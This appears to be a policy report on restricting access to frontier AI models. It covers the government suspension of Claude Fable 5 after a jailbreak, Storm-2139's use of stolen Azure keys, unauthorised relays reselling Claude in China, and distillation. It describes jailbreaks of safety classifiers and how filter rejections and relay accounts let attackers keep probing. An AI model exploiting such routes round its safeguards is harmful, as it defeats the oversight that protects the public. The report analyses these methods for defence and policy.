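US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The directive therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a customer in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, but blocking traffic from other countries would not have been enough, because relay servers can hide where a request comes from and a user's location does not establish their citizenship.

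Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking its direct customers would not have been enough, because many people use Claude through software built by other companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the restriction could reach any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to the models. Neither the anonymous codes that some application developers attach for each user nor an organisation check like OpenAI's would have shown every user's nationality. A precise ban would have needed identity checks at every company in the chain, but the order took effect immediately.

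Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in London lost access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

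### What Amazon's finding implied

Officials and Anthropic disagreed mainly about what the jailbreak implied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws Fable 5 had found minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every current model has such weaknesses. Many experts agree that no known technique prevents all jailbreaks.

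Anthropic's later account disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside experts came to similar conclusions about the report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that the findings were far from dangerous.

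This is good evidence that the demonstration itself did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, since a less capable model can match Fable 5 on an easy flaw and fall far behind on a hard one. Officials were worried about the capability behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other models did not pose a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

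Some of the government's distrust predated Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would get Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. This earlier distrust may help explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak gave little reason to withdraw that model, since Anthropic had already lifted the model's security safeguards for chosen partners. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Amazon's technique, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with it.

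### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. The company then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique, and unreported techniques are much harder to stop. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

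On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud hosts to follow. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had few customers and Anthropic knew all of them by name. Officials could therefore approve a list of users, which they could not do for a product open to the public.

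In his letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It also agreed to report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds. Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further:

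- For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, government testers will get earlier access to the model and its safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, because developers and governments had no agreed measure of when one was serious. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would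 score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score at or near the bottom. Officials might not accept a scale that a party to the dispute wrote after the event, although Anthropic invited criticism and says it drew up the scale with partners.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still negotiating. At the government's request, OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for trusted partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026), whose names it had shared with officials. CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration then approved a broad release, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July.

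OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues against making this kind of access process the norm, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders who need them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government checks before release, but sharing a list of customers with officials went beyond that. After the Fable directive, one person told Axios that the US now had "a de-facto licensing regime".

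For customers, though, a delay is much easier to manage than a recall. Most of them got GPT-5.6 about two weeks late, but none had built a product on it that suddenly stopped working.

### How well the safeguards have held up

Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the top rating on its scale. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes stress tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. Someone posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5 soon after its launch, but Anthropic disputed that it gave meaningful help with sophisticated attacks, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

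This record is encouraging but incomplete. The lack of a known critical jailbreak doesn't rule out less severe ones, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from testers it engaged. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A determined attacker would use longer conversations and unpublished techniques, so AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak is at least as informative as that result. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on AI chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which shows how seriously it takes the problem but not how many weaknesses remain.

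The safeguards have also become less disruptive. In August Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. In September it said Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, the main behaviour at issue in June, though it still may not write exploits. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

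Anthropic has also relaxed its 30-day retention rule, allowing eligible businesses to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until its new system for checking text in the customer's own cloud is ready. In June it had defended the rule as a way to study and counter jailbreaks, so it is temporarily giving up one of its defences for these customers.

### The cost of a single switch

The directive showed how fast a government can stop access to a model that only one company runs. Less than five hours passed between the letter and the shutdown. Nobody can stop access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. That speed would be valuable if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak.

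In the earlier formulas, a shutdown stops all misuse of the model but also blocks every legitimate request. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on s, the share of blocked misusers who can find a substitute. For the flaws in Amazon's report, s was close to 1 because GPT-5.5 could also find them, so the shutdown prevented very little misuse. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, s would have been much lower, because hardly anyone could get a comparable model elsewhere. The case for the shutdown therefore depends on how broad the jailbreak might have been, and 90 minutes was very little time to determine that.

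Most of the harm fell on legitimate users. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Businesses that had built it into their products had to find every tool that used it and test a replacement. Anthropic limited the damage by keeping its other models running. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8, and security partners presumably still had Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker than Mythos 5 on cyber tests. Foreign partners waited longest, and in September Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1, the next version, only to US organisations.

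Anthropic could have taken a middle course by widening its cyber filter while it studied Amazon's report, sending almost all security requests to a weaker model as its classifiers already did with biology requests. Users would have lost help with security work but kept Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic shares the blame for the outcome if Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak, but by the company's own account the government gave it hardly any time to consider a narrower remedy.

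The shutdown could also make companies more reluctant to report weaknesses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage AI labs from being open with the government. A cloud host might also hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak if its own customers could lose access to the model as a result. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can send it possible jailbreaks directly. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

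## Stolen Azure keys and the role of cloud hosts

Anthropic and OpenAI vet the customers who get their most permissive models, and US officials approved a list of organisations before Mythos 5 became available again. These checks establish who a customer is when it applies. After that, the customer's software usually identifies itself with an API key, which works for anyone who has a copy. In 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used other companies' keys to make sexual images of celebrities on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

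### How Storm-2139 got in

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through a service called Azure OpenAI, which in 2024 included the image generator DALL·E. In late July of that year, Microsoft discovered that someone was using keys belonging to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to generate images that its rules prohibit. Microsoft concluded that the keys were stolen.

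An Azure key is a random string of 52 characters, so nobody can guess one. But programmers sometimes publish code that contains a key, and thieves use tools to search public code for them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* attributes the thefts to credentials exposed in public sources. But in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company says it does not know how the group got all the keys. At least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in leaked data.

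Microsoft describes three roles in the group. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels, and users made the images. A user typed a description into a simple program, which passed it to a relay server. The relay forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key, so it looked like an ordinary request from a paying customer. Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, while the companies that owned the keys lost usage they had paid for.

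Some users seem to have wanted only cheap access. Of the seven users Microsoft sued, three did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. The theft of model access is called "LLMjacking", as in the title of Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is. One person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with over 3,500 users, but the claim is unverified and the sender may have been a rival.

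Thieves have since found targets that yield more keys than public code. Many companies send all their AI requests through a gateway, a server that can hold keys for several model services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into gateways running the LiteLLM software and collected the credentials stored there. A company can lose all its keys this way even if it has never published one.

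### Why vetting the customer did not help

Azure OpenAI had stricter entry rules than most online services. Microsoft set eligibility criteria, required customers to give accurate names, locations and contact details, and forbade them to rent or lend the service to anyone else. The group got round these rules by using the accounts of companies that had already passed. Microsoft had no reason to turn those companies away, since they were who they claimed to be. In the earlier formula, a stricter identity check raises g, the share of misuse stopped, among people who apply in their own names, but not among people using someone else's key.

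Microsoft also lets selected customers turn off its content filters, and anyone who stole such a customer's key would get unfiltered access too. Microsoft does not allege that this happened in 2024. The group had to work around the filters, and its software showed members when Azure rejected a prompt, which helped them learn which prompts would get through.

One remedy is to stop using long-lived keys, as Anthropic will soon require of some vetted security customers. Azure customers can log in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which issues temporary tokens tied to a person or program. Microsoft recommends this for software in regular use, although keys are the default for most Azure services. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can use either method for most Claude models but should use tokens for the Mythos line. A leaked token works only until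 it expires, but an intruder who controls the customer's server can keep requesting new ones.

Microsoft's monitoring detected misuse that its entry checks could not. Its systems look for harmful content and suspicious patterns in a customer's traffic, and staff can examine what the systems flag. Microsoft normally emails the customer and lets it explain or fix the problem. This works well for a theft because the email may be how the victim finds out. Suspending the account would stop the thief but also break the victim's own products, so replacing the key is usually better. Microsoft replaced the stolen keys, but the group's activity continued for about seven weeks after Microsoft first noticed it. Microsoft does not explain the delay in its complaint.

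### The lawsuit and its results

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It argued that the court had authority partly because the companies that manage all .org and .net addresses are based in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation before the company knew who most of the group's members were.

After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. On 27 February Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its claims include computer fraud and racketeering. It also made a trademark claim, because Azure attaches metadata naming Microsoft as the source to each image. The group's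 relay could remove this metadata, and any label that relies on such metadata can be removed in the same way.

Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. No judgment, arrest or criminal charges appear to have been publicly reported since then, so the claims remain allegations.

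Microsoft treats the infighting as evidence that lawsuits deter this kind of crime. It shows that the case frightened one group, but it is weak evidence about others. Microsoft said in its complaint that the defendants would probably start again if they got more keys. Another exposed key for the same model works just as well as the old one, so replacing one key achieves little unless companies also stop leaking new ones. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, helps by scanning public projects for exposed keys and alerting the companies that issued them.

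### What a cloud host does

Besides running the model, a cloud host usually checks customers' credentials, bills them, filters requests and acts on abuse. Microsoft does all of this for OpenAI's models on Azure. Because OpenAI never receives Azure customers' prompts or the model's responses, it cannot use its own records to detect that a customer's key has been stolen.

Microsoft handles only the customer's account and access controls for Claude. Microsoft announced in 2026 that Claude now runs inside Azure, but Anthropic still operates the model. Microsoft calls Claude a "Non-Microsoft Product" and, according to its guidance on safety evaluations, has not evaluated the model itself. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards can flag text for the company's safety team to review, so some text can leave Azure. A consultant quoted in the article said a large Dutch bank does not allow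 Claude on Azure because of how it handles data.

This arrangement splits the evidence of misuse between two companies. Microsoft knows which customer an account belongs to and how it logs in, while Anthropic has the prompts. A login from an unfamiliar place and a sudden change in what a customer asks for are both good signs of a stolen key, but neither company automatically has both.

### How the hosts monitor for abuse

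The hosts' current documents differ in who runs the monitoring, who may read a customer's text and which customers can avoid storage or review:

| Route | Who monitors for abuse | Who may read flagged text | Who can avoid storage or human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft staff | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
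| Claude Fable on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic staff | Eligible businesses, temporarily |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | Nobody, as far as AWS describes it | Eligible customers who ask AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | Eligible businesses, until 31 December 2026 |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Google | Google staff | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, by default |
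| Claude Fable and newer GPT models on Google Cloud | Google and the model developer | Google staff | Projects that the developer approves |

Microsoft stores less customer content on Azure than it did at the time of the lawsuit, when it kept all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days unless the customer had an exemption. By default, AI models now review suspicious traffic without storing it, and staff step in when necessary. Customers can adjust how strict the content filters are but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Customers approved for reduced monitoring are exempt from storage and human review, although automated checks may continue. Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. If the automated checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review or lose some of its access.

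AWS has changed its rules on access to Bedrock customers' text several times. An earlier version of its documentation said that no person would read the text, that Bedrock would not store it, and that AWS might give model developers its classifiers' scores but never the text. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* objected that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker. AWS now keeps the text to itself, and its own staff review flagged requests.

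This change gave customers more privacy, but Anthropic lost the stored text it would need to find patterns across Bedrock requests and now depends on AWS to notice them. The retention rule met resistance even at Microsoft, a rival host, which limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

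Google Cloud's rules for storing prompts depend on the model. For ordinary Google models, it may store prompts for up to 90 days, but only after a classifier flags something suspicious. For Claude Fable and Mythos and for newer GPT models such as Astra, it stores everything, and both Google and the developer search the stored data automatically. Before a customer can use these models, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept a special addendum. Google Cloud used to offer a form to opt out of logging for ordinary models, but its newest rules no longer list one.

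Google is more lenient with its own specialist security model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon that answers more cyber requests. Google can store prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment, but its staff are not allowed to read them if the customer has a Master Agreement, a contract separate from Google's online terms. Google presumably vets the customers who get this model, but a major customer may still face less human scrutiny using it than using the ordinary version of Claude Fable.

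All three hosts reserve some exemptions for customers they know well. This makes sense for deliberate misuse, which is much less likely from a large bank than from an anonymous new account. It makes less sense for key theft, because a thief who takes the bank's key gets the bank's exemptions, and a few thousand extra requests are easy to miss in its normal traffic. Hosts could address this by requiring expiring credentials from any customer that wants weaker filters or monitoring.

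### Who answers for a stolen key

Under Microsoft's customer agreement, the customer controls its end users' access and "is responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply" with the agreement. The clause fits misuse by a customer's employee or app user, but it is less clear whether a thief counts as one of the customer's end users. AWS similarly makes customers responsible for what they and their end users enter and generate. Neither AWS nor Google addresses stolen keys in its abuse-monitoring documentation.

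In its lawsuit Microsoft treated the companies as victims and accused the defendants of draining their balances, but it did not say in the complaint whether it had refunded them. There is a good argument for customers and hosts sharing the loss, since either would have less reason to guard against theft if the other bore all of it. Only the customer can keep a key out of its published code, but the host is better placed to notice when a key that was used to summarise invoices starts being used to generate pornography. However the loss is divided, these terms offer nothing to the women in the images, who had no contract with anyone in the chain.

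### Anthropic's ownership rule on other companies' clouds

Key thieves pose as a customer the host has approved. A company can also open an account in its own name that passes the host's checks but breaks the model developer's rules. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on use from unsupported regions, such as China, to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore barred from using Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country.

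In mid-2026 the Financial Times found that Chinese companies were still using Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Ant reportedly gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries' accounts on cloud platforms, including Azure. None of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law, but it did break Anthropic's terms.

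A host can easily check that a billing address is in Singapore, but enforcing the ownership rule also requires finding out who owns the company at that address, perhaps through several layers of holding companies. On Azure, Microsoft has the account records and Anthropic has the prompts, so Anthropic may notice signs of use from China without knowing who the customer is. On Bedrock, AWS has both the account records and any stored text. Anthropic can write the rule into its terms, but it needs the host's help to find many of the companies that break it.

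The host has less reason to check who owns a customer. Anthropic describes itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are incorporated. If so, a host that sells many developers' models would have to investigate a customer's owners for one supplier, then turn away a customer whose business is legal. The same customer might be allowed to buy another developer's model on the same platform. Contracts between hosts and developers could solve this by requiring ownership checks and penalizing hosts that skip them, but the companies don't publish those terms.

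Anthropic says it works with its partners to identify and ban accounts that break the rule. It reportedly looks for clues such as a computer's time zone, targets relay services that forward requests from China, and asks for government ID when an account looks suspicious. These measures work better against individual users than against subsidiaries. An engineer in Singapore has a Singapore time zone and a valid passport even if the employer's parent company is Chinese. The relay services form their own market, and some of their operators use free cloud credits instead of stolen keys.

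### Identity checks for cloud customers

Governments could require cloud companies to find out more about their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes this requirement for companies that rent out the computing power used to train AI. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most powerful chips but not from using the same chips remotely.

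Egan and Heim propose that the US government set a threshold for the total amount of computation a customer uses. Cloud providers would check customers above it, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who match official descriptions of high-risk entities. They prefer this to a ban on Chinese use of US clouds, which they expect would push customers towards other suppliers. Cloud access also gives a government more control than a chip sale does, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip is hard to recall.

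The scheme targets people who train powerful models. Egan and Heim explicitly exclude the computing power used to run finished models, although they note that overseeing it might be a future policy tool. Storm-2139's computing use would have been far below any threshold meant for frontier training, because generating a few thousand images takes very little computation. Even with a threshold of zero, the records would have listed the companies whose keys the group stole.

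In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own or control a business. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 order by President Trump about foreign hackers' use of American servers, and the reporting duty on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the rule appears never to have become final.

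It would probably not have applied to most sales of model access anyway. It covered cloud services on which customers run software they choose, whereas someone who buys Claude through Bedrock only sends requests to a model the host runs. Extending it to such sales could help with the ownership rule, because hosts would already have asked who controls a Singapore subsidiary, but it would not help against stolen keys.

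The main objections concern privacy and cost. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule aimed at foreigners would require providers to collect information about everyone, and those records would be worth stealing. Egan and Heim reply that providers already count customers' chip-hours to bill them, so monitoring computation requires no new loss of privacy. This is a good answer for usage data, but not for passports and ownership records, which many providers would be collecting for the first time.

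Checks also cost money and slow down sign-up, which now takes minutes on many services. Large hosts could manage this more easily than small ones, and foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. Egan and Heim's threshold exempts nearly all customers. No such threshold exists for misuse of a finished model, because a single request may be harmful. A rule against misuse would therefore have to cover a huge number of harmless customers. Hosts could instead ask for proof of ownership and expiring credentials only from customers who want the most capable models or weaker safeguards. They already ask some of these customers to apply, so the extra cost would be much smaller.

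## Unauthorised resale of Claude and GPT access

Storm-2139 used other companies' keys, but a reseller can also open its own accounts and sell access to people whom the model developer would turn away or who want a lower price. Model developers allow some companies to resell their models. The unauthorised trade, which mostly serves customers in China, differs from authorised resale in how much the reseller hides from both the developer and the customer.

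### What an authorised aggregator passes on

An authorised aggregator such as OpenRouter discloses which company will process a request. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenRouter forbids users to misrepresent their identity or bypass access restrictions, and requires them to follow the rules of the model's developer.

OpenRouter doesn't check for everything it forbids. An app company can register its users with OpenRouter, but registration only labels them. It doesn't create a login, and marking a user as inactive doesn't stop that user's requests. The model developer receives only a scrambled identity, so neither OpenRouter nor the developer knows who the user is. If something goes wrong, however, the developer knows that the request came from OpenRouter, an identifiable company under contract, and can ask it to deal with the problem.

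Unauthorised resellers offer no such contact. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German security research centre, call these resellers' services "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They define a shadow API as one that sells access to private models in places the developer doesn't serve, uses the reseller's own credentials and doesn't document where requests go. They therefore left OpenRouter out of their study.

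### How transfer stations work

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and signing up requires a foreign phone number and payment card. Resellers get around these obstacles with servers abroad, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and sends requests to the transfer station, which forwards them through one of its own accounts and returns the answers. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade in 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, relying on informal conversations and public sources.

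Several kinds of business take part in the trade. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, and others provide phone numbers or payment cards. Relay operators run the servers and replace accounts that the developer bans. Their customers include programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers on the shopping site Taobao. Few businesses do more than one or two of these jobs, so after a relay is shut down, its suppliers and customers can find another.

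Qian puts the usual price of resold access at 10 to 30% of the official price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found ten relays charging less than 6% of list price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60). At that price, the operator either paid almost nothing for the accounts or isn't delivering what it advertises.

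Qian describes three ways operators profit. The simplest is to get access cheaply, through free trial credits, other people's unused quota or student discounts. An operator can also split a flat-rate subscription among several customers, which is profitable because heavy use costs far more at official API prices. Some operators use stolen credit cards, though it is hard to tell how many.

Cloud hosts' promotions are another source of cheap access. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude, which told customers that it pooled accounts with bonus credits, such as the $100 that AWS gives new customers. It charged 5 to 15% of the official price and had 881 users. A similar service, Ecomagent, said it used credits for startups, and its sample output suggested that it reached Claude through Google Cloud. In these cases the host pays for the discount and the account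 is with the host, and Anthropic may have no direct relationship with the account holder.

Operators can also profit by giving customers a cheaper model than the one they ordered, or by charging them for more text than they need to send. Finally, they can sell logs of the prompts and answers that pass through the relay. Records of an AI agent fixing real software are valuable for training other models. Some Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access only attracts customers and that most of the profit comes from the logs, though nobody has verified this. Datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate online without a clear source, but they could have come from elsewhere.

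### Whether customers get the model they pay for

The CISPA researchers looked for unauthorised resellers in the published code of papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one such service. Searching GitHub for the services' web addresses brought the totals to 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

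Zhang and colleagues then tested eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on each of three popular services. They sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed this identity check. On servers the researchers had set up themselves, the check wrongly failed only 3% of the honest ones, so false alarms probably explain very few of the failures.

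Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of a small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B, but four of the eleven failures matched a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A service's price did not predict how far its accuracy fell short of the official API's.

Qian mistakenly describes the study as an audit of all 17 services. She also cites Gemini 2.5's score on medical questions, which fell from 84% on the official API to 37%, as evidence of swapping. But the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the identity check on all three services. The researchers suspect that the services had limited its reasoning to save money. They didn't test Claude, so the share of Claude customers who get another model remains unknown.

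### How large the trade is

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The relays ran on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so it is hard to shut them down by pressing a few hosts. There are probably far fewer than 80,000 sellers, because the count is of servers and some developers run their own relays to keep their prompts private.

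Team Cymru recorded connections from over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong to one group of relays on American servers. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru said this could fit automated, large-scale querying, but it couldn't read the prompts. Ordinary programming could look the same, because coding assistants resend long stretches of code with each request.

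In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is under 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

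### What a relay does to each control

| Control | What changes when a request comes through a relay |
|---|---|
| Regional block | The provider sees the relay's location |
| Identity check | The check covers whoever opened the account |
| Ban | The relay loses an account and moves its customers to another |
| Monitoring one account | The account contains many people's requests |
| Monitoring across accounts | One person's requests may be spread over several accounts |
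| Trained refusals and filters | Nothing, if the relay uses the real model |

The last row matters because Qian argues that the relay operator, not the model developer, controls how the model runs for these customers. That claim overstates the problem. The operator controls the account, but Claude still runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud host, where filters can check every request. Someone who asks Fable 5 to write ransomware through a relay should get the same refusal as a direct customer.

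A relay makes it safer for attackers to keep trying jailbreaks, which weakens Anthropic's plan to catch them early. If Anthropic bans one of the relay's accounts, the attacker can continue through another, while innocent customers who shared the banned account may lose access for a while. The application developer's identifier for each user would help, but the relay has no reason to supply an accurate one.

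Providers can still detect some misuse that passes through relays. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through data attached to the requests, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. It has also used Clio, its tool for finding patterns across conversations, to identify a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam. These campaigns were large and repetitive. A person who split one dangerous project into a few harmless-looking questions, spread over several accounts, would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

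### Whether dangerous users take this route

Qian argues that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same route as a programmer in Shanghai who wants cheap coding help. The route clearly exists, and few resellers seem to ask customers who they are. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks involving AI, also lists cyberattacks and targeted phishing as possible uses of resold access.

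These sources don't show how much of the traffic is harmful. Team Cymru couldn't read any of it, CISPA studied academics, and the 24,000 accounts Anthropic reported were copying Claude's abilities. The low prices and the popularity of coding tools suggest that most customers buy access for ordinary reasons. Even a tiny share of dangerous use could matter, because a single successful biological attack could do enormous harm.

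Relays also have drawbacks for a serious criminal. The operator can read all the prompts and may sell them or use them for blackmail. A customer who pays for Claude may get a weaker model. Running an open-weight model privately avoids exposing prompts to an operator, so a relay would mainly attract someone who needs abilities that open-weight models lack and is willing to trust a stranger.

In the earlier formula, relays push s, the share who find a substitute, close to 1 for people whom Anthropic blocks only because of their location or identity. The value of s may be much lower for people whose requests the model itself refuses, since the model would refuse the same requests through a relay.

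### Distillation

The US government has worried more about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, than about harmful requests. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that companies often distil models legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

The individual prompts may be harmless. Anthropic's example is a request for careful data analysis, which looks suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Refusing dangerous topics would not stop this, because the answers are harmless until someone trains a model on them. The immediate harm is commercial, because the competitor gets results without paying for all the research behind them.

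Distillation may also create security risks. Anthropic says that models trained this way probably won't keep the original's safeguards, and that Chinese companies could pass the abilities on to the military. If the companies publish the weights, anyone can use the models. Distillation could therefore raise s for every kind of misuse, including among people who have never used a relay. The size of the increase depends on how much of the models' ability comes from distillation rather than the companies' own work, which is disputed.

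In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, a joint advisory of September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They said that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But some of the advisory's details conflict. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied American models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025.

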